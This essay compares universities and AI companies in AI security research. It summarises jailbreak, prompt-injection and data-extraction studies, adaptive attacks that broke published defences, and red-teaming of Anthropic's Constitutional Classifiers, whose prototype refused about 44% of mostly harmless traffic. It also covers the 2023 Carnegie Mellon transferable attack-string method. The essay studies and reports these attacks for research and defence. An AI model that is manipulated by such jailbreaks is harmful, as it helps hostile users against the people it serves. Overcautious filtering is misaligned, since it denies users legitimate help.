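# Universities and companies in AI security research: who should lead, and what incentives shape each

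## What AI security research is and what it would mean to lead it

AI security research studies how people can attack AI systems, misuse them or make them leak data, and how to prevent this. A newer branch uses AI models to find and repair flaws in ordinary software before attackers can exploit them. Universities and the companies that build the models, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all do this research. Universities and companies differ in computing power, access to the models and freedom to publish, and researchers disagree about which are better placed to do the work.

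Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two fields by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption. But an attacker can change the message and recompute the checksum, so protecting against deliberate tampering requires a secret key. Similarly, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, while one that a hostile user has manipulated into writing malicious code has a security problem. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, however, includes malicious use under safety, and this inconsistent terminology makes it harder to count papers in each field.

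### Four examples

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains much of the field's vocabulary. One of its examples is the manipulated input. Small changes to an image of a stop sign can make a vision model classify it as a speed limit sign, though a person would often notice nothing odd.

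A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. A user might ask a chatbot to play a character whose personality conflicts with the chatbot's rules, and the character then gives an answer that the chatbot would otherwise refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although the expert time needed to find one was rising for some models. Protection also varied between companies, according to the government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

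Data extraction means recovering training data from a model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) gave commercial models a short passage from the beginning of a book and asked them to continue it. If the reply was close to the real text, the study kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 supplied text on a direct request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak. The method did not always succeed. The main concern with extracting a novel is copyright, but with a model trained on medical records it would be patients' privacy.

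In the last example, AI is the tool and ordinary software is the target. In October 2024 Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google DeepMind built with Google's vulnerability researchers at Project Zero, found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) reported the flaw to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day, before the faulty code had reached an official release. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

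### Who can look, and whom they tell

The SQLite case also shows coordinated disclosure working smoothly. In this practice, the finder tells the developer first and publishes only once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed, so that attackers do not learn of it while users are still exposed. Some developers also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A bounty gives outsiders a reason to look for flaws and a way to report them, but the developer decides which ones count and how much to pay for them.

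How a developer releases a model strongly affects what outsiders can find. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, inspect them, and retrain the model or strip out its refusals. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders can only send it queries and read the replies. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack with full knowledge of the system "white-box" and one with little or no knowledge "black-box". White-box testing shows how a system holds up against the worst case. It includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence under test. Black-box testing is closer to what most real attackers can do.

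Some jailbreaks that researchers develop on open-weight models also work against closed ones, so outsiders can learn something about closed models without inside access. But they still cannot see the filters, logs and monitoring that a company has put around its own product.

### Bagchi's argument

Saurabh Bagchi, a professor of electrical and computer engineering and computer science at Purdue University, asked where this research belongs in a two-part blog post for Communications of the ACM, *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?* (2025). He bases his case for industry on computing power, data and pay. No university team tries to train a large model from scratch, because doing so costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and companies pay researchers several times what a doctoral student earns.

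In the second part, Bagchi answers each point. Universities cannot train the largest models, but Meta, Google and Mistral AI have released open-weight ones, and adapting such a model takes far less money and data than building it. Researchers have also released large public datasets. As for pay, salaries in AI departments have risen, many professors hold part-time company posts, and there is a steady supply of students who want to learn and will accept low wages for a few years.

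Bagchi ranks academics' freedom to speak, which he calls "the lack of a muzzle", above all of this. Academics make their names by finding vulnerabilities and can talk about them. He writes that company researchers are often forbidden, explicitly or otherwise, from exposing flaws in the products that make money. He grants that a professor can successfully combine university work with a company affiliation, but he thinks this route is narrow because the affiliation often limits the professor's freedom to discuss that company's weak spots. He mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind in March 2025.

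Bagchi is a university researcher arguing for universities, and he does not count the flaws each side has found or the findings companies have suppressed. His point about open-weight models is sound, though it means academic work depends on what companies choose to release. His claim about the muzzle is more interesting but too broad. Companies have a motive to keep quiet about flaws in their own products, but not about flaws in other people's software. Google, for example, announced the SQLite discovery with evident pride.

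University researchers are not always free to talk, either. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) write in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that AI companies typically give their academic partners very limited access and require company approval before publication. They give no figures for how common this is. If they are right, a professor who needs a company's data may face much the same limits on speaking publicly as the company's employees.

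### Four meanings of "lead"

Bagchi's question is hard to answer partly because "leading" a field can mean at least four things: choosing its questions, finding flaws, building defences that people use, and being believed by the public. Each requires different resources.

Choosing the questions takes independence and some influence over what others work on. An academic can spend three years on a problem that no product team has asked about, if someone funds it. Companies influence the agenda by deciding which models to build, which of them outsiders may study and which results to publish. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives pull company research towards testing and adjusting models before release, and away from studying what happens after the public starts using them.

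Finding flaws takes skill, time and access, and who has the advantage depends on the model being tested. A student with an open-weight model can find a new class of attack. For a closed model, the developer's employees can examine its internals and have records of how users have tried to abuse it. Neither universities nor company labs have a monopoly on finding flaws, since AISI, a government institute, has also found jailbreaks.

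A university team may invent the best defence against jailbreaks, but only the developer can deploy it in a closed model. With open-weight models, even the developer's reach is limited, because it can't change copies that people have already downloaded. Bagchi acknowledges that putting a fix into the real software or model almost always takes cooperation between academics and industry. In the SQLite case, too, Google found the flaw but SQLite's own developers repaired it.

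Leading the field also depends on being believed. In 2025 Google announced, in *A summer of security*, that Big Sleep had found another SQLite vulnerability, this time with the help of intelligence from the company's threat analysts. Google described the flaw as critical and said that only attackers had known of it. This claim is more impressive than the one from 2024, because it means the agent helped to prevent a real attack, but it is also harder to check. SecurityWeek reported, in *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, that Google refused to share any details of how the agent had stopped the attackers. Google may have had good reasons, such as protecting the source of the intelligence, but outsiders have to take its word for how much the agent contributed.

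A company can lead in finding and fixing flaws but lag in credibility, for related reasons. Controlling the product lets it deploy a fix the same day, but also gives it a commercial interest in how the flaw is portrayed. University researchers have less of a stake in the product but often have less evidence, because the company owns the logs needed to settle the question. Their independence makes their findings more credible only when they have access to that evidence.

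### How much each side publishes

The most convenient way to measure leadership is to count papers, as Strauss and colleagues have done. They work mainly at the Social Science Research Council's AI Disclosures Project, which wants companies to open more of their data to outsiders. Their count covers generative-AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Each institution gets credit for its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four adds half a paper to OpenAI's total.

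| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 |
| Other generative-AI papers | 3,140 | 1,272 |
| All generative-AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety and reliability share | 12% | 17% |
| Average citations per paper, all generative AI | 22 | 78 |

Safety papers made up 12% of the universities' generative AI papers and 16% of the companies', according to a footnote in the paper by Strauss and colleagues. Dividing by the figures labeled "All Generative AI" (3,140 and 1,272) gives 14% and 20% instead, but those figures evidently leave out the safety papers. Adding them back gives 3,578 and 1,527, which exactly match the totals in the main text. The company share calculated from these totals still differs slightly from the footnote, apparently because of rounding. The universities published more safety papers, but safety made up a somewhat larger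 share of the companies' smaller output.

The five companies were cited more, however, with 119,845 citations across all their generative-AI papers against 78,858 for the six universities. Google DeepMind alone had more than the top four universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. The gap may be larger, since the data omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. These counts are decent evidence that companies shape what other researchers read and build on, but weaker evidence of quality, since papers about a famous product are cited partly because of the product.

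None of these figures measures security research alone. "Safety and reliability" covers topics from bias to governance, and "privacy and security" is only one of its eight categories. An AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract and could assign each to only one category, so a study that tests models against jailbreaks may well be counted under "testing and evaluation". The search terms favoured language models and other generative systems, which leaves out much of the older work on fooling image classifiers. The six universities also don't represent all of academia. They exclude Purdue, where Bagchi works, and Ohio State, where Lin and colleagues wrote their definitions.

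The larger omission is work that never becomes a paper. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which developers report how they tested a model before release. They collected research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI but not from Google's, so the Big Sleep announcement is probably not in the count. They also cite a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had slowed its research releases for competitive reasons, which would make a company look less active as it became more secretive. Private flaw reports and the fixes that follow them do not appear in a database of publications. Only four papers in the collection deal with moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both to prevent misuse of their products.

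## Published defences and the tests that broke them

A count of papers gives equal weight to defences that work and defences that fail. In three studies, from 2018, 2020 and 2025, researchers designed adaptive attacks against published defences and compared the results with the original claims. Of the 34 defences they tested, 32 failed completely or in part.

### Three rounds of tests

The first two studies dealt with image classifiers and manipulated inputs like the altered stop sign. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences that ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. The papers proposing them claimed that all nine could withstand attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven of the nine made the usual attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool. The team broke six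 of these completely and the seventh partly.

Most of the nine papers used the same set of small photographs, which a standard classifier labels correctly about 95% of the time without an attack. The new attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for the six broken defences, and to 55% for the seventh, whose original tests used an easier set of images. The remaining two defences trained the classifier on manipulated images and were 47% and 15% accurate under attack. The better of these two still got more than half of the attacked images wrong, but its result was consistent with the claims in its paper, so it was possible to evaluate a defence properly in 2018.

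The share of new defences that their authors tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr's team chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got around all of them with existing tools, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a classifier with no defence. Many defence authors had reused an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence and had not changed it to suit their own. The team reported every defence it had selected, not only those that were easy to break. It also contacted all the original authors, and all but one group, which did not reply, agreed that the attacks worked.

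In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text planted in something a model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. One defence, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed public test but 96% of the paper's new attacks. Another, MELON, let through 76% when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did. The new attacks' lowest success rate was 71%, against a filter called PIGuard.

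More than 500 people also joined an online competition to break the defences by hand. Where the study compared the two approaches directly, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. The twelve results do not rank the defences, because the team mostly kept each defence's original test and these tests differ in difficulty. The team also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so its results show that someone can break these defences, but not how much it would cost a criminal to do so.

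| Study | Authors' institutions | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | MIT; UC Berkeley | 9 | 6 broken completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Stanford; Google; University of Tübingen; MIT | 13 | All 13 broken, most down to the accuracy of an undefended model |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI; Anthropic; Google DeepMind; ETH Zürich; Northeastern University; HackAPrompt; AI Sequrity Company; MATS | 12 | All 12 broken, most with attack success above 90% |

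The results hardly changed over seven years, but authorship shifted from universities to AI companies. The 2018 study had three authors, all at universities, and the 2020 study had four, three of them at universities. Of the fourteen authors in 2025, nine worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and only two at universities. Carlini co-wrote all three studies, first at Berkeley, then at Google and then at Anthropic. The companies gained much of this skill by hiring researchers from universities.

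The 2025 study also counts against the broadest version of Bagchi's claim that companies muzzle their researchers. One of the twelve defences it broke, Model Armor, is a Google product, and six of its authors worked at Google DeepMind. This shows that a company's researchers can publish a flaw in something their employer sells, though a single case can't show how often companies allow it.

### Why a high score can mislead

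The failures recur partly because of what robustness means. A defence is only as good as its performance against the attack that suits it worst, and an attacker is free to look for that attack. Suppose a test uses *n* harmful requests, and let *b(i, a)* equal 1 if the defence blocks request *i* under attack *a* and 0 if it does not. Robustness is then

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\, b(i,a)$$

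where the minimum covers every possible attack. No study can try every attack, and leaving some out can only raise the minimum or keep it the same. A measured score is therefore an upper bound on robustness. The true figure may be equal to it or far below it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a published score can overstate a defence's robustness. An old, public attack gets two of 100 harmful requests through, so the defence's developers report that it blocks 98%. A second team designs two new attacks. One gets 30 requests through and the other gets 40, with ten requests common to both. Separately, these attacks give the defence scores of 70% and 60%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given request, and together they get 60 requests through, including the original two. The defence is therefore at most 40% robust. Further attacks on the same requests could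 lower that figure but not raise it.

Only a proof can give a lower bound on a defence's robustness. Some researchers prove that no input change below a certain size can fool their classifier, and Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their study because they had such proofs. These guarantees often do not extend from small models to larger, more realistic ones, so most defences are supported only by test scores.

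Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none. Researchers are poorly placed to show this for their own defences, because they have limited time and every hour they spend on attacks makes them less likely to have a good result to publish. Many therefore test against a fixed list of known attacks, which takes little effort and makes papers easy to compare. Nasr and colleagues argue that adaptive testing of language-model defences is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago. They advise academics to try to break their own defences and to release the code so that others can try too.

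Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the problems researchers now study in language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than those in earlier work on image classifiers. Anyone can check whether a classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog, but it takes expert judgement to decide whether a chatbot's answer is detailed enough to help someone make a weapon, and two experts may disagree.

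### Why there are more attack papers

If breaking a defence is easier than building one, the literature should contain more attack papers than defence papers. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University sorted the works cited in 16 systematisation papers, which survey and organise the research on one topic. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24. The ratio was 2.10 at security conferences and journals (189 to 90) but 1.12 at AI ones (332 to 297).

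All four main security conferences published more attacks than defences, with ratios from 1.95 to 3.50. The large general AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR published slightly more defences than attacks, but computer-vision conferences published far more attacks. What researchers publish therefore seems to depend on the community that reviews it as well as on the difficulty of the problem.

But the overall ratio depends heavily on which surveys are included. One of the 16, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and five defences. Another, on provable robustness, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Adding up the counts in Zhang's appendix, without removing duplicates, gives a ratio of about 1.4. Leaving out the first survey lowers it to 1.1, while leaving out only the second raises it to 1.9. Zhang acknowledges that citations in surveys show how their authors see a field, not everything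 the field has produced, and that surveys cite few recent papers. A further set of 21 surveys gave an average ratio of 2.15, but only 15 of them had figures for both attacks and defences.

Zhang's main explanation is that the two kinds of paper face different standards. One success against one model can be enough for an attack paper. A defence has to work for many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slow or useless, and a later paper may still break it. Zhang also suggests that showing a weakness is often an academic problem, while fixing it is an engineering problem inside a company's product. Companies have little reason to publish those fixes, so more defences may exist than the public record contains. This fits the shortage of papers on moderation and filtering in Strauss and colleagues' data.

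Zhang considers two replies. The first is that a field should understand its threats before it builds defences, so an excess of attacks may be healthy. Zhang accepts this for new topics but not for areas such as adversarial images, where researchers have spent years mapping the attacks. The gap also widened between 2017 and 2022, as the field grew. The second reply is that enough defences have been published but too few are in working products, so the field needs engineering. Zhang partly agrees, but answers that protections which exist only inside companies do not add to shared knowledge. The second reply seems stronger, because 32 of the 34 defences in the three studies did not hold up, and more papers of that kind would improve Zhang's ratio without protecting anyone.

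Attack papers can also be of little use. Rando's essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, in the ICLR Blogposts series, compares the jailbreak literature to ImageNet, an image-recognition test on which researchers competed for years to gain a few points. He writes that the typical paper takes a model already known to be vulnerable to one method and shows that a variation works 5% better. Researchers still test new defences with one of the original automated jailbreaks, not its slightly improved successors. Rando wants authors to attack systems whose makers claim they are robust, or to find a new type of weakness.

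He reports that some colleagues replied that even minor papers train people and build a community, and he largely agrees. Others said that systems are getting harder to break. He accepts this too, but attributes most of the improvement to closed products with many hidden layers, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to learn why they work.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

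Anthropic built a defence of this closed, layered type, which was not among the twelve that Nasr and colleagues tested. Constitutional Classifiers are two filters around the company's Claude models. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the reply as Claude writes it and can cut it off partway. Each filter is a language model that Anthropic trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. The "constitution" is a written list of what to allow and what to block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a model without safeguards to write examples of harmful and harmless text, then translated and rephrased them for variety. If a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

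Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system worked, gave them feedback on a first attempt and offered up to $15,000 per report, paying out $95,000 in all.

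The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and has a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the company claims only "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level.

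The prototype was robust but unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chatbot, and nearly all of the refused traffic would have been harmless. The team then trained a second version that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude on its own. It raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

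These figures describe two systems. The red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the low refusal rate belongs to its successor. The successor's 95% comes from a fixed collection of attacks. Some of these were designed against classifiers, but no attacker adjusted to the system's responses. The figure is therefore an upper bound of the kind that misled many academic researchers about their own defences.

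The choice of target also drew criticism from Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. He was disappointed that only a jailbreak covering every question would count as universal, because he thought one that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reason that making such a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with most of them. This is a sensible reason to care most about universal jailbreaks, but partial ones can still do harm, particularly in the hands of someone who already knows most of the steps. The team published the partial results, so readers can apply a stricter standard.

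In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page updated after the test, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a jailbreak the company judged universal and another with one it called borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

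The company noted that the public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants had an automatic grader, which no real attacker would have, to tell them when an answer was good enough, and the company did not update the filters during the week. Both points are fair, but a real attacker would not have been limited to seven days.

### The successor and the outside attacks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all at Anthropic, 2026) reported that further red-teaming had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the earlier design, meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of them worked on all eight, and finding one of those took an average of 27 hours. The same paper presented the design's replacement. Disclosing the flaws was much better than staying silent, but a company can admit a flaw most comfortably when it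 has a replacement ready.

The new system judges each reply together with the question that prompted it. To keep costs down, it first uses a probe to check the activity inside Claude as it writes. Only the roughly 5.5% of exchanges that look suspicious go on to a larger filter. In about 1,736 hours of testing, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

| | Previous generation | New production system |
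|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming attempts | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities found | 13 | 1 |
| Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Refusals of real traffic | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Extra computing, relative to the previous generation | 100% | 3.5% |

The saving in computing is the clearest improvement. The paper emphasises that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure comes from the 2025 study. In the paper's own comparison, the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like gain is small. The new system may well be more robust, but this is uncertain because the test found only one vulnerability. If the new system were as weak as the old one, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

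Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. In February 2026, researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford published a fully automatic attack, which AISI believes is the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. It also worked against a filter that OpenAI uses for GPT-5. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), attackers had previously relied on people to find jailbreaks, because the filters reveal only whether they have blocked a message. AISI disclosed the attack to the developers.

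*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later tested this attack on three Claude models that Anthropic had already released, using 25 harmful biology prompts and the company's latest filter. The attack evaded the filter on 92% to 100% of the prompts for each model and reduced the models' measured ability by less than 5%. Earlier jailbreaks had often made the model much less competent. In Anthropic's own tests, two of them had cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues had warned that attackers would probably find methods that reduced ability less, and attackers did so within months.

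Judged by the worst case, the company's defence failed as the academic ones had, but it held up better in terms of effort. In its first public test, hundreds of people took five days to beat it, and a year passed before anyone announced an automatic attack. Nasr and colleagues did not measure how much effort an attacker would need to beat the twelve defences they tested, so a direct comparison is impossible. Developing the automatic attack also triggers many blocks, so a company that watched for accounts with many blocked messages might catch the attacker before the attack was ready.

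### What a university could not have done

Neither money nor the basic idea was the main obstacle. The two bounty programmes paid out $150,000 between them, which a well-funded research group could raise. A university team can write a list of rules, generate examples and train a filter for an open-weight model, and could even build the probe on such a model.

A university did not have Claude itself or the people using it. Anthropic trained its filters from its own closed models, and used versions without safeguards to produce the training examples and the reference answers for grading jailbreaks. It measured false refusals on real conversations, and in December 2025 it ran the new system alongside its live service for a month. A university can estimate false refusals from public collections of chats, but these may differ from the chats of a company's customers.

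Anthropic also had a commercial reason to do the work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the company described it in 2025, allowed it to release models with dangerous capabilities only if its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, so a good filter let it sell a more capable model. Anthropic therefore had to consider the filter's cost and how many customers it annoyed, which academic reviewers tend to care less about. A defence that refused 44% of requests might have made an interesting paper, but no company could sell a model that used it. The same incentive gives Anthropic a reason to conclude that its safeguards are good enough, and the company chose the questions, set the threshold for success and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal.

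Academic rewards favour attacks on defences. ICML, one of the conferences from which Tramèr and colleagues took the defences they tested, listed *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* in its 2026 programme. The paper meets Rando's standard because it attacks a system whose makers had good grounds to call it robust. This was also the most useful work available to people outside the company, who could not improve the filter but could show that it was weaker than the published tests suggested.

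Outsiders can check robustness in this way, but not most of the other claims. The refusal rates come from private conversations, the figures for computing use come from Anthropic's own systems, and Sharma and colleagues left out some details of the method to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders also cannot tell how many real attackers have got past the filter, or whether Anthropic notices an account that triggers hundreds of blocks. That last point now matters especially because the best defence against the automatic attack depends on monitoring that only Anthropic can see.

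## The 2023 Carnegie Mellon attack and university access to computing

Anthropic built its filters with resources that no university has, but university researchers had already produced a widely noticed attack using very few resources. In July 2023 a group led from Carnegie Mellon University published a method for generating jailbreaks automatically. The researchers developed it on small open-weight models, then found that the same jailbreaks worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose parameters they had never seen.

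### From open models to closed ones

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that automatically searches for a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, makes a model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Andy Zou was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, where Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson were professors. Zifan Wang, a former student there, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Zou also had a post at the Center for AI Safety, and Kolter had one at the Bosch Center for AI. The university's announcement named only these four. A December 2023 version of the paper adds Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, then at Google DeepMind, as authors. Both also co-wrote the 2025 paper on tests of twelve defences.

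Fredrikson said the group had not set out to attack commercial products. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had tricked Meta's open-weight chatbot and were discussing the result when Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, a closed model. They were surprised that it worked.

A single string worked for most requests on open-weight models. The researchers tested it on 100 harmful requests they had not used to develop it, and it succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They tested the closed models on 388 requests, using strings developed on Vicuna and Guanaco, a similar open model.

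| Closed model | Request alone | Best short string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as successful if any of three short strings, or the long string made by joining them, produced a harmful answer. The PaLM 2 figures are not quite comparable with the others because the researchers looked at eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful.

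The large difference in the attack's success rate between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 has at least three possible explanations. Claude 2 may have been more robust. It also seemed to have a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model. Zou and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that Vicuna resembled GPT-3.5 more than it resembled Claude. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and work on image classifiers had shown that attacks carry over especially well between a model and its imitations. The group suggested training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the success rates rose. Anthropic could have investigated the question directly, but outsiders first had to build a substitute for the model.

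### A few days' notice

The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had learned of the methods earlier that week. Kolter told *Wired*, in remarks that Fast Company repeated, that the notice gave the companies time to block the published strings but not attacks of this kind in general, and that the group had thousands more strings.

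In their statements to Metz, none of the three companies disputed the findings. Anthropic's interim head of policy said the company was looking for ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was working to make its models more robust. Google said it would keep improving Bard's protections. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer".

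A few days is very little notice for a software flaw, but a longer delay would probably not have produced a fix, because nobody had found a general defence against similar attacks on image classifiers in almost a decade. The researchers withheld some of their strings but released their code, arguing that the method was simple and any dedicated team could have discovered it. They expected little added harm "for the time being", because people were already sharing handmade jailbreaks, but thought the danger would grow as models began to act on their own. Their case for full publication therefore depended on the limited abilities of chatbots in 2023, and a group with a similar attack today would need to justify publication given what current models can do.

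Today's closed models also have more protection around them. The strings worked by getting a model to agree, but an attacker who does this with a current Claude model may still have to get past Anthropic's separate filters. Later researchers have found that strings made this way often don't transfer, even to weaker models. The success rates from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would work on current products.

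The Carnegie Mellon group used open-weight models to search for attacks and needed only a few queries to try the results on a closed model, so OpenAI would have had almost nothing to notice until the attack was ready. This was one advantage over the automatic attack that AISI and Oxford researchers published in 2026, which triggers many blocks on the closed system.

### What four chips can do

The group ran its experiments on one or more Nvidia A100s, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. The A100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing, and each one the group used had 80 gigabytes of memory. The Center for AI Safety provided the computing for many of the experiments, and the US military and the National Science Foundation (NSF) helped fund the work.

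Many academics have hardware on roughly this scale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Some arithmetic shows what four GPUs can and cannot do. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

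where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads. For every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²², operations.

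An A100 can do at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision normally used for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, four chips would do about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and would need 168 million seconds, or 5.3 years.

Finding an attack string takes far less computation. With the settings in the 2023 paper, one search tries up to about 256,000 candidates. Suppose each is tested on 25 requests and two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 100 tokens per test. Testing requires only predictions, which take two operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Four chips could finish in 14 hours at the same 40%, or in less than a week if the code ran ten times more slowly.

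Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that developers of frontier models increasingly withhold the numbers that go into the formula, the size of their training data and the number of parameters. The table below therefore uses 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models, as an illustration.

| Task | Operations | Four A100s | 1,000 A100s |
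|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a 7-billion-parameter model using 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 hours | Under a minute |
| Search for an attack string | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 14 hours | Under 4 minutes |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 5.3 years | 8 days |
| Train an illustrative frontier model | 10²⁶ | 6,300 years | 25 years |

A company with 100,000 A100s could do the last job in about three months. Newer chips would shorten all these times but leave their ratios unchanged.

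Universities can still train some models from scratch. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, all at Brown University, timed the training of various models on the kinds of GPUs that academics have. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, had originally taken three days to train on 64 GPUs. They found that four GPUs could replicate it in 18 days, with less than half the total GPU time.

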